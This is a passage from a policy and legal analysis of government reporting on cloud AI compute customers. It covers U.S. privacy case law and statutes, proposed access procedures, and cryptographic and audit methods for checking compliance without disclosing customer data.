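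Congress would do better to write an express exception for defined reports, because it could then attach conditions. The most important condition would limit what an agency may do with records it already has, since the act restricts only what the provider may disclose. Without that limit, the FBI could ask Commerce for the start-up's card number and login addresses and skip the subpoena it would need to get them from the provider. Records that stay with the provider avoid this problem, because Commerce has no copy to pass on.

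### Bank slips, hotel registers and phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court first applied it to mass financial reporting in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the law behind currency transaction reports. The Court held that making banks keep records was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see the records. It also upheld the requirement to report large cash transactions as a reasonable demand on banks, which were parties to those transactions. It did not rule on the depositors' objection to domestic reports, because none had claimed to have made a reportable transaction. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

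In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey business subpoenaed a suspect's checks and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in records he had voluntarily shared with a bank, a principle that became known as the third-party doctrine. Congress responded in 1978 by giving individual bank customers a general right to notice and a chance to object. Cloud customers have no such right for records other than content.

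*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned the rights of the business that keeps the records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to police on demand, and police could arrest an owner who refused. The Supreme Court left the record-keeping duty in place but struck down the inspection power because owners could not contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court expected few owners to need such a review, and it said an administrative judge would be neutral enough to conduct one.

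Phone location data gets stronger protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records with a court order under the Stored Communications Act. The Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to access seven or more days of such data, even though the phone company holds it. Complying with the act therefore doesn't always satisfy the Constitution.

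The U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's location data on every phone within 150 meters of the bank. Google first supplied data without names on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held that this was a search even though it covered only two hours, and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. The Court also compared location history to emails and documents that people keep on a company's servers but regard as their own, which should help cloud customers protect their content.

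The Airbnb case is the closest to cloud reporting. New York wanted to catch illegal short-term rentals, and its 2018 law would have made platforms send the city each host's name, contact details, nights rented and income every month, whether or not anyone suspected the host. Had the law applied in 2016, it would have covered more than 700,000 bookings on Airbnb alone. Judge Engelmayer blocked it in January 2019, before it took effect. He found that platforms had no way to contest a demand before complying, and that the city had not justified collecting so much when it had sent the two platforms in the case only 15 targeted subpoenas.

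That ruling was preliminary. Airbnb and the city settled in 2020, and New York switched to quarterly reports that left out rarely rented homes.

### Is a compute report more like Miller or Airbnb?

The government would cite *Miller*, because the start-up gives its name, payment details and order to the provider in the ordinary course of business, much as a depositor gives a deposit slip to a bank. A report triggered by a threshold also resembles the cash reports that the Court upheld in 1974, and it would cover few companies. The government could also cite *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (Brasher, 2025), which concerned the Corporate Transparency Act, the 2021 law that makes companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. A federal appeals court held that this "uniform and limited reporting requirement" did not violate the Fourth Amendment on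 its face.

That decision may not last. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Scott Bessent* (2026) shows that the small businesses asked the Court in April to hear their case and that the government opposed the request in August. Texas Top Cop Shop (2026), an equipment retailer, filed a separate petition against the same law.

A provider would cite *Airbnb* to argue that its list of customers and what they rent is its own confidential business record, whatever rights the customers have. Data Protection Report (2019) stressed that the New York ruling protected the platforms' privacy, not the hosts'. Courts have allowed lighter protection in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms. New York did not persuade the judge to add home rental, and cloud computing has an even shorter history of regulation. The New York law also placed no real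 limit on how the city could use or share the data, and the draft cloud rule has much the same gap.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft was also weak on advance review. It would have given a provider accused of failing to file 30 days to explain in writing why it should not pay a penalty, and the Secretary of Commerce another 30 days to decide. The Secretary runs the department seeking the penalty, so the review would not be neutral. Government lawyers could reply that they would have to sue to collect an unpaid fine, but New York unsuccessfully made a similar argument about challenges in state court. Letting a provider contest a report before an administrative judge, with no penalty while the judge decides, would largely solve the problem.

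On balance, the government has the better case for a short report on a very large training run, but the weaker case for a monthly list of every customer, which would nearly duplicate the provider's customer database. The draft's training report falls between the two because it would cover few customers but include unnecessary payment and login data. Removing those fields would make the report easier to defend in court.

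*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* probably don't change this much. Google recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, and Carpenter's phone company recorded his about 101 times. An engineer who logs in to the start-up's account twice a day leaves two entries, and an IP address often reveals only a city. The small number of entries doesn't settle the matter, because the Court said in *Chatrie* that a small amount of protected data is still protected. But the Court also contrasted location data with bank records, and a provider's invoices are more like bank records.

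Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine remains. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, calls its decline a "slow death", and Justice Gorsuch asked in *Chatrie* whether the Court meant to give it "a quiet burial". But the commentator Fallon cites a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A court could treat cloud invoices the same way, so customers shouldn't rely on the Constitution to protect those records.

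The Brazilian start-up is in an even worse position, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the U.S. Constitution. Only the provider could bring the case, but it might prefer to stay on good terms with the agency that licenses its chips.

### What limits the agency afterwards

The draft would have protected foreigners' records better than Americans' while the provider held them, but Americans' records are better protected once a federal agency has them. The Privacy Act generally stops an agency from disclosing someone's file without written consent, and lets that person see the file, correct it and sue over some violations. Only American citizens and permanent residents have these rights. If eleven of the start-up's twelve engineers are Brazilian and one is an American living in São Paulo, the eleven Brazilians have no rights under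 the Act.

Even an American named in a report might have no rights under the Privacy Act, since the act mainly covers files that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number, and Commerce could file the report under the company's name. A 2016 law extended some Privacy Act rights to citizens of certain allies, mostly European countries, but not Brazil. Congress or Commerce could give everyone named in a report the same rights, regardless of nationality.

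Company secrets are better protected from public disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The act also protects foreign companies. But a company can't sue under it directly, and an employee who passes a report to another agency for official reasons probably has legal authority to do so.

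The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in a 2019 case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much grocery stores earned from food stamps. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The start-up's chip count should qualify if Commerce promises to keep it private.

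When an agency considers releasing commercially sensitive information, it normally notifies the company that submitted it, which for a cloud report is the provider. A start-up that rents the computing power knows best what a rival could learn from the report, but it might not get the notice, so a reporting rule should require the agency to notify both companies.

Some reports would also be covered by a confidentiality law, depending on the legal authority the government used to collect them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars public release of license applications and related information unless Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. That ban should cover the lists of remote users that chip exporters submit under the January 2026 rule. The cloud draft relied on emergency powers instead, so its reports would not automatically have had the same protection. They would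 have fallen under an existing Commerce regulation that restricts public release but allows sharing with other American agencies and allied governments for national security purposes.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry, has a third set of confidentiality rules. In September 2024, Commerce proposed using the act to require quarterly reports from developers of large AI models and owners of large computing clusters. The act protects information if the president considers it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidentiality. A developer that reports on itself can make that request, but a start-up reported by its cloud provider depends on the provider to make it. This part of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

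These laws mostly keep reports from the press and competitors, and do much less to stop a trade official from reading a report that another official collected for cybersecurity.

### Working models of restricted access

The Treasury's database of beneficial owners has the most detailed access rules. Federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement can search it directly, but must record a reason for each search. State and local police need a court's authorization. Foreign governments must send requests through a federal agency, which passes on the answer. Banks can see a customer's report only with that customer's consent, and their regulators can see what the banks obtained. Misusing the data can bring a $250,000 fine and five years in prison.

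The database now contains much less than Congress intended. Treasury exempted domestic companies and American owners in March 2025, and the exemption was still in force under an interim rule in January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update*. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) estimated that about 12,000 foreign entities would still have to report. Treasury now enforces far less than the full statute, which the Eleventh Circuit upheld (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*, 2025).

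Two cybersecurity laws rely more on limiting what officials can do with the data than on who can see it.

| Law | What companies share | Main limits on the government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Transparency Act (2021) | Names, birth dates, addresses and identity documents of owners | Access by tier; a recorded reason or a court's authorization | In force, but narrowed to some foreign companies |
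| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Signs of an attack, such as a malicious IP address, voluntarily | Use only for listed purposes; no regulatory action against the company's lawful activities | Lapsed in October 2025; Congress then revived it for short periods, most recently until September 30, 2026 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Serious incidents within 72 hours, ransom payments within 24 | Use only for listed purposes; generally no enforcement based solely on the report | Companies have to report only after a final rule, which the government postponed from October 2025 to May 2026 |

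The 2015 law shows how Congress can deal with the ban in the Stored Communications Act. It lets companies share signs of an attack despite any other law, but requires them first to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Relying on temporary protections is risky, however, because after the law lapsed in October 2025, companies could no longer count on its protection for anything new they shared.

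Both cybersecurity laws encourage candor by protecting the company that makes the report, which is often the victim of the attack. A compute report is mainly about the provider's customer, so copying those limits word for word would protect the provider and leave the customer exposed. A cloud law would have to extend the ban on unrelated uses to cover information about the customer. It couldn't prohibit enforcement altogether, since the reports are partly meant to help enforce export controls, but it could stop tax or competition officials from searching them for cases.

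### An access procedure for the start-up's record

Suppose the start-up rents 50,000 chips starting January 1, 2027, at its provider's data center outside the United States. Commerce receives a short training report on January 15, with no ownership details. A few days later, an export officer gets a tip that a company in Shanghai secretly controls the start-up. The following procedure combines parts of the models above with what the courts have required.

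1. Stated purpose. The officer writes down the question, which is whether the start-up's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a country that the export control covers, and lists the fields that would answer it. "National security" alone is not an acceptable purpose.
2. Approval. A supervisor can approve a search of the report that Commerce already has. The ownership file is still with the provider, so an administrative judge outside the export bureau must approve that request. The provider has five working days to object and faces no penalty while the judge decides.
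3. Query. A separate records unit sends the request and returns only the approved fields. It first asks for the parent's name and country. If the answer doesn't resolve the tip, the officer can apply to see the individual owners' names.
4. Log. The system records the officer, time, purpose, approval and every field the officer opens. The officer can't edit the entry.
5. Onward sharing. If the FBI wants the file, it gives its own purpose and obtains the same subpoena, order or warrant that it would need at the provider. Its copy keeps the original limits on use and the original deletion date.
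6. Notice. Commerce tells the start-up within 30 days what it opened and why, and the start-up can correct mistakes. The judge can allow a delay.
7. Audit. The department's inspector general checks a random sample of searches, along with every search that covered more than ten companies, and compares the stated purpose with the fields opened.
8. Sanction. An officer who searches without a valid purpose loses access and may face prosecution. Commerce deletes the information and can't use it in a licensing decision, and the start-up can claim damages.

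Current law doesn't clearly allow the second step. The ownership file would probably require a court order in a criminal investigation, so Congress would have to authorize that step for export cases. It could make the rest of the procedure a condition of the new power.

The separate approval for owners' names comes from the *Chatrie* case. Police first asked for more data on all 19 users, and Justice Jackson noted that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The warrant did not require them to. A provider with less money or confidence than Google might not have resisted, so customers' privacy would have depended on which company they used.

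Auditors have to read what officers write in the purpose field, or meaningless entries will pass, as random ZIP codes did at the tax agency. They should also be able to question an officer about a search that looks proper but never led to a case.

Similar rules should apply inside the provider. Its compliance staff need to see the identity file, but its sales team and any staff who develop competing AI models do not. A log of employee access would let the start-up's auditors check this, and the provider could give them that log without showing it to the government.

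Outside approval is practical for large customers because there are few of them. If Commerce received 200 training reports a year and officers wanted the ownership file in one case out of five, a judge would handle 40 requests. At two hours each, that is 80 hours, or two working weeks. Investigations of attacks from small accounts would produce many more requests, so it may be more practical in those cases to keep the subpoena for a customer's name and require a judge's approval for login histories longer than a few days.

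### Speed and secrecy

Investigators have two reasonable objections to this procedure. An attacker may abandon a rented server within hours, before the provider's five days to object have passed. Notice can also lead a guilty customer to destroy evidence or move to another provider.

An emergency route would address the first objection. A senior official could approve immediate access to the account holder's name and one day of logins, then ask the judge to review the decision within 48 hours. American wiretap law uses that deadline for emergencies. If the judge refused, the agency would have to delete the data and could not use it.

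Review after the fact is weaker protection than review beforehand, even with a short deadline. Deleting a file doesn't stop an official who has read it from following the same lead another way. The judge will also know what the search found, and a request that would have looked weak beforehand can seem justified once the search has turned up something suspicious. Officials may also learn to describe ordinary requests as emergencies, so the emergency route should cover only a few fields. An export case like the start-up's, where the rental lasts two months, would rarely qualify as an emergency.

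Delayed notice would meet the concern about secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) allows officials who obtain stored content without a warrant to delay notice for up to 90 days at a time if it might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm an investigation. The same grounds would work for compute records, with a judge approving each extension.

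The delay takes away an innocent customer's best chance to correct an agency's mistake. Suppose Commerce opened the start-up's ownership file on January 20, 2027, and confused the start-up's parent company with a Chinese company of a similar name. A 90-day delay would end on April 20, seven weeks after the start-up's rental ended. If Commerce had meanwhile told the provider to cut off the start-up's access to the chips, the start-up would have lost its training run without knowing why. An agency should therefore have to end the delay before it takes any action against the customer, except to stop an attack in progress.

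A security-cleared lawyer could argue the customer's side while the request remains secret, as outside lawyers sometimes do in the American court that approves intelligence surveillance. The lawyer could challenge a vague purpose or an excessive list of data fields but, because the request is secret, couldn't ask the customer for information that might clear it, such as who its parent company is.

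## Can an authority check compliance without receiving customer data?

An authority can check some facts about customers without receiving the customer list. Established cryptography can show, for example, whether a provider serves a company on a watchlist or whether one company rents from several providers. Certifying what a customer's software did is harder. Researchers have done it for single chips and short computations, but not yet for a training run on thousands of chips.

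Much of this work follows structured transparency, an idea that *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) applied to fields from medical research to credit scoring. Structured transparency means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then enforcing that decision. The paper describes three obstacles. First, anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Second, information comes in bundles. A driver's license proves someone's age but also shows their address, and the birth date isn't credible proof without the rest of the card. Third, an overseer appointed to prevent misuse could also misuse the data.

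The paper also distinguishes privacy from verification. Hiding a calculation's input data doesn't stop someone from inferring the data from the result, and neither hiding the data nor preventing that inference shows that the data were genuine or the calculation correct. The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft cloud rule would have given providers credit for privacy-preserving analytics, but it named no method, and methods differ widely in which of these problems they solve.

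### Comparing customers with a secret watchlist

Sanctions lists are public, so a provider can check its customers against them without any cryptography. Checking is harder when the authority's list is secret, for example because it names suspected front companies. If the authority sends the list to a provider, an employee may warn a customer, or the provider may close the account before investigators have any evidence. If the provider sends its customer list instead, the authority learns who all the customers are.

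Private set intersection finds the entries that appear on both lists and hides the rest. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) explains a version designed for banks. If the authority suspects the companies with registration numbers 3 and 7, and the provider's customers are companies 5 and 7, the method finds company 7 and hides companies 3 and 5.

1. The authority writes a formula that equals zero only for its suspects: f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7) = x² − 10x + 21.
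2. It encrypts the coefficients 1, −10 and 21 and sends them to the provider. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers without being able to read them.
3. For each customer number d, the provider picks a random number r, calculates r × f(d) + d in encrypted form and returns the answer.
4. The authority decrypts the answers. For company 7, f(7) is zero, so the answer is 7, which is on the watchlist. For company 5, f(5) is −4, and if r is 6 the answer is −19, which matches nothing.

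Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes the answer for company 5 look random. The provider never learns that company 7 matched, so it can't warn the company.

Some information still leaks. The authority can count the answers to learn how many customers the provider has, and the provider can count the coefficients to learn how long the watchlist is. The provider can then refuse a list with more names than a judge approved. The protocol also assumes that both sides follow the rules. An authority that encrypted three zeros would get the whole customer list back, because f(d) would be zero for every customer. The provider can prevent this by supplying the first coefficient itself, which is always 1. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that someone who repeats the matching often enough can reconstruct an entire list, so a rule would have to limit the number of searches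 too.

A match also singles out a particular customer. *DP-PSI* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds randomness to the output to prevent this. This method suits companies that want joint statistics, but the randomness could hide the one company an export investigator is trying to find.

Private matching is the most mature of these methods. Financial intelligence units in the European Union have used it to compare suspects for more than a decade, through a system called FIU.net. It works best with registration numbers, because names vary. *Privacy-preserving Fuzzy Name Matching for Sharing Financial Intelligence* (Kasyap, Atmaca and colleagues, 2024) lists misspellings, abbreviations, nicknames and reordered names, some of them deliberate. Its method cuts each name into three-letter pieces, turns the pieces into a numerical signature and compares the signatures while they are encrypted. Searching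 for 1,000 names took about 100 seconds in a list of 10,000 and about 1,000 seconds in a list of 100,000.

Data traffic was a bigger problem than time. Looking up 100 names in a list of a million generated 314 gigabytes of traffic. Grouping similar names beforehand reduced this to one or two gigabytes, but the search then missed slightly more true matches. A provider with 40 large customers would hardly notice the traffic. It would still face the usual trade-off in matching beneficial owners, because a loose comparison flags innocent people with similar names and a strict one misses a suspect who spells a name differently.

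### Why hashing a name does not hide it

When a developer splits a training run among four providers, the authority has to recognize that the four reports concern the same company without learning which company it is.

One seemingly easy solution is for each provider to hash the customer's registration number and report the resulting code instead of the name. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can run the function backward.

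But the authority can run the function forward on every possible customer. If 10 million companies might rent computing power, and an ordinary computer can hash a million registration numbers a second, the authority can build a table of every code and its company in ten seconds. For people, adding a year of birth to the name multiplies the possibilities by about a hundred, which raises the time to about 17 minutes. Hashing can protect a long random password, but it doesn't protect company names and numbers, because they are listed in public registers.

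A keyed pseudonym, like the codes suggested earlier for older records, fixes this by using a secret key. Providers that share the key still produce matching codes, but the authority can't build its table without the key. In the four-way split, each provider reports that customer 7C41 performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the past twelve months. The authority adds the four reports, gets 1.04 × 10^26, and only then asks for the customer's name.

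Anyone with the key can still build the table, so giving every provider the key would be risky. A separate body could hold the key and generate codes on request, up to a limit for each provider. Standard techniques let a provider disguise the registration number before sending it, so that the key-holder doesn't learn who the customer is either.

The codes also reveal patterns of use, which can identify a customer. If customer 7C41 doubles its computing in March, and a newspaper reports that a certain start-up doubled its computing that month, anyone reading the reports can probably work out who 7C41 is. Changing the key every year limits how long a history anyone can assemble, and it doesn't break the totals because each report covers twelve months.

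Heim and colleagues called for a way for providers to exchange this kind of information privately, and they noted that few companies can supply enough computing for a high-risk run. The arrangement would therefore not need to include every small hosting company. The cryptography is routine, but nobody seems to have built such a system for compute reports.

### Three key-holders, any two of whom suffice

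Once a total crosses the threshold, someone has to look up the name. With threshold decryption, no official can do this alone, because the authority stores the names encrypted and several bodies each hold a share of the key.

Suppose the key is the number 17, and the holders are the Commerce Department, an administrative judge and a privacy board. Whoever sets up the system draws a straight line that passes through 17 at x = 0, such as y = 17 + 5x, and gives each body one point on it:

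- Commerce: x = 1, y = 22
- The judge: x = 2, y = 27
- The privacy board: x = 3, y = 32

If Commerce and the privacy board combine their points, the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. One step back from 22 gives 17, the key. Commerce has only one point, and a line through it could start anywhere, so Commerce can't learn anything about the key from its share alone. Real keys are far longer, and each holder applies its share to the encrypted record separately, so nobody ever assembles the whole key.

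Any two holders can open the record, so Commerce and the privacy board could do so against the judge's wishes. If the law requires a judge's approval, the record needs an extra layer of encryption that only the court can remove. The provider would be a poor choice of holder because it has its own reasons to please the agency.

Requiring every key holder to agree is safer against abuse, but a single lost share can make the data unreadable. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the people who design these systems, had to annul its election because decryption required key shares from all three trustees and one had lost theirs. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), the association decided to repeat the vote with a system that needs only two of the three shares.

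If each holder has a 1 percent chance of losing its share in a given year, the difference is large:

- All three shares needed: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 percent chance of losing the records
- Two of three needed: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

The drawback is that two dishonest or frightened holders can open a record, where it would otherwise take three. The split also gives little protection if the same minister appoints all the holders, and it stops protecting a record once they open it.

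### Counts and totals

Officials who only want to follow trends don't need to identify any company. Differential privacy adds random noise to a published statistic so that the result looks much the same whether or not any one customer is in the data. A parameter called epsilon sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one customer can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, which is about 2.7 when epsilon is 1.

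The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest effect that one customer can have. With the most common method, its standard deviation is √2 times that effect, divided by epsilon. At epsilon 1:

- Number of customers, where each customer adds 1: √2 × 1 ≈ 1.4
- Total operations, where one customer may add up to 10^26: √2 × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

A provider with 40 large customers would publish a count within 3 of the true number about 95 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to show whether the industry is growing. The method also protects the lone Brazilian customer that an exact count would reveal. A true count of one could easily be published as zero or three, so officials would also learn very little about Brazil from the figure.

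Published totals would be much less accurate. If the 40 customers performed 2 × 10^26 operations between them, the published total would be wrong by more than 0.69 × 10^26, or about a third of the true figure, half the time. It would be negative about 7 percent of the time.

This problem arises because the customers are few and differ enormously in size. If 10,000 customers performed the same total of 2 × 10^26 operations and none could exceed 10^23, the noise would be 1.4 × 10^23, less than 0.1 percent of the total. A statistician could similarly cap the 40 large customers by counting at most 10^25 operations for each. This would reduce the noise to a tenth, but it would undercount the largest runs, which officials most want to see.

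When customers are few, an authority should therefore ask for counts. It could ask how many customers fall into each of several size bands. Each customer belongs to only one band, so the standard deviation of the noise in each count stays at 1.4. It is better for one trusted body to add up the providers' counts before adding noise, because if ten providers each add their own, the standard deviation of the combined count rises to about 4.5. Frequent publication weakens the protection, because four quarterly counts at epsilon 1 amount to epsilon 4 for a customer who appears in all of them, and the factor of 2.7 becomes about 55.

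### Hardware that vouches for software

Confidential computing uses chips with a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents even the provider can't read. It might certify facts that an invoice can't show, such as whether a Chinese-owned retailer's chips run only the exempt recommender systems, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave proves what software it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the list of hashes. To rule out an old report, the person checking sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed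 report. They then compare the hashes with those of the approved software.

The hashes identify the software but don't show what it does. Someone trustworthy must have read the retailer's program before its hash can confirm that a recommender system is running. If the retailer won't show all of its code, the enclave can restrict the hidden parts to a list of approved functions that can't send data out. This protects confidentiality, but it would not reveal whether the hidden code recommends products or trains a language model.

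The same paper reports the most advanced test so far. Outside evaluators ran their own secret safety questions on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using one Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The setup was meant to keep Google from seeing the questions and the evaluators from seeing the model's weights. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of test data. The paper relies on Nvidia's figure of less than 5 percent for the slowdown. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

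The evaluators still had to take some things on trust. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code in time, so they accepted some software that they couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that its hash was right. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report, so the evaluation relied partly on the company being evaluated.

Other projects provide parts of the method. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ties a test result to the hashes of the test code, the data and the model, but it ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents a system that links an output to the exact operation that produced it, with negligible slowdown.

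Scale is the main technical obstacle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to fine-tune or use a large model entirely inside enclaves, because of limits on memory and speed. The Gemini test weakens that objection for a model that fits on one chip, but not for a training run on 50,000 chips. Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as their next step.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

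A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in a chip maker, to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps for AI models. The company first publishes a short fingerprint of its model or data, which prevents it from changing them later. It then expresses the computation as a long list of equations. The verifier sends random challenges, and a company that cheated anywhere will almost certainly fail one. Checking a claim about a sum of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds of challenges.

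Checking takes seconds or less, but producing the proof can take far longer than the computation itself. Xia and colleagues collected these results:

| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | Up to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
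| zkLLMPoT | Main operations in one check of a trained model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| Attestable | Text that a model generated | 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

If the factor of 1,000 applied to the Brazilian start-up's 60-day rental, proving the whole run on the same 1,000 chips would take about 164 years. Better methods will reduce this time, but they need to improve greatly before anyone can prove a large training run step by step.

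Checking the finished model takes much less computation than checking its training, because the work doesn't grow with the length of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes this approach. Its benchmarks cover fourteen model configurations on a single chip, with synthetic data and total times calculated by adding up the time for each operation. The proof shows that a model performs as well as its developer claims on questions an auditor chose. It doesn't show how many operations the training took, so an authority can't use it to determine whether a run crossed a reporting threshold.

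Proofs about a model's answers are closer to practical use. Attestable's 53 tokens a second is faster than most people read. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and judged that the technique still needed research. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of the overhead by checking a random sample of the computation. This gives strong statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

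An authority could also ask for proofs about records, which are tiny compared with neural networks. If each provider signed a customer's monthly compute totals, the customer could prove with little computation that twelve months of totals add up to less than 10^26 operations, without revealing any of them. But the proof would still be valid if the customer left out one provider's totals.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would make it easier to answer questions that arise later. The developer fingerprints its training data and model once, and an auditor can request a proof about them if it later has reason to. As with a held record, the authority receives nothing until it asks.

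### Designs that exist only on paper

Several proposals aim to show that a data center has no hidden workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure processor beside each AI chip could issue a receipt for every job. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips for 60 days, enough for about 1.04 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If its receipts show 0.7 × 10^26 operations in small jobs and the processors confirm that the chips were idle the rest of the time, no large run can be missing from the receipts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this design as needing research. It rates a scheme that would require several governments to approve a training run cryptographically as even further away, with no prototype.

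*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random, and the company would have to show, inside a secure facility, that the original data matched its declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of exposing at least one false record. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

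This design gives the authority very little data, but the company has to store everything that passed through the cables for as long as the agreement requires, so that it can answer a later challenge. For a data center that runs a chatbot, that includes users' conversations. A treaty between rival states might justify storing this much, but it would be a strange result for a domestic rule meant to minimize data.

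In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such devices with secure chips, power sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They expect that states could eventually verify large-scale AI work this way, but say much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker.

### False records, chip makers and small providers

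None of these methods can correct a false record. If a front company named the wrong parent when it opened its account, private matching will report no match even if it works as designed. A digital signature shows which provider supplied a record, but the provider may have relied on a forged document. This is probably the most serious objection for export control, because hidden ownership is the usual problem and these methods depend on the ownership the customer declared.

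Attestation also gives chip makers more power. The company that certifies the chips could certify a false one or choose whose software or hardware to support, and a leak of its keys would undermine every report that depends on them. Intel's earlier enclaves suffered a series of published attacks, some exploiting voltage or processor timing. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for on-chip verification, since a government may not believe a certificate from a rival country's manufacturer. Relying on one American chip maker may be acceptable for an American licensing rule, but China would be much harder to persuade.

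Cost matters most for small providers because much of it is fixed. If a matching system costs $300,000 a year to run, a provider with 100,000 customers pays $3 per customer, while one with 100 customers pays $3,000 per customer. A shared service would help. Exempting companies that don't have enough chips for a reportable run would also help, although attackers who need only one server could still use the exempt companies.

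### An auditor on the premises

An independent auditor could keep customer data out of government without any of this technology. The auditor reads the files at the provider's site, where they stay, and sends the authority a short statement, such as "all 40 large customers checked; two need a license". The authority learns about as much as it would from private matching.

The auditor can also question the records. A matching program accepts whatever registration number it receives, but a person may notice that three supposedly unrelated customers share an address, and can telephone them. Reviewing the files of 40 large customers at three hours each takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. For small accounts, the auditor can check a random sample. As with hashed traffic, a sample of 3,200 paper files would give a 96 percent chance of finding a problem that affects one file in a thousand. At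 20 minutes per file, that takes about 1,070 hours, which is feasible for a large provider but not for a small one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An annual visit could come ten months after a 60-day training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says low-tech methods will likely be critical if governments need verification soon. It also recommends building AI data centers separately from others, so that inspectors see less unrelated business.

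The structured transparency paper's warning about overseers also applies to the auditor. An auditor who has read the files of 40 AI companies knows more about the industry than almost any official, and may later get a job offer from one of those companies. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. The authority could appoint the auditor and bill the provider, forbid the auditor from copying files, and bar the auditor from working for AI companies for a few years afterward.

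For large customers, the best arrangement available today is probably an auditor combined with keyed pseudonyms. Coded monthly totals would reveal a run split among several providers while it was under way, and the auditor would periodically check that the totals matched the invoices and that the ownership files were believable. Once attestation works on whole clusters, it could replace this arrangement for narrow questions, such as whether the recommender exemption applies.
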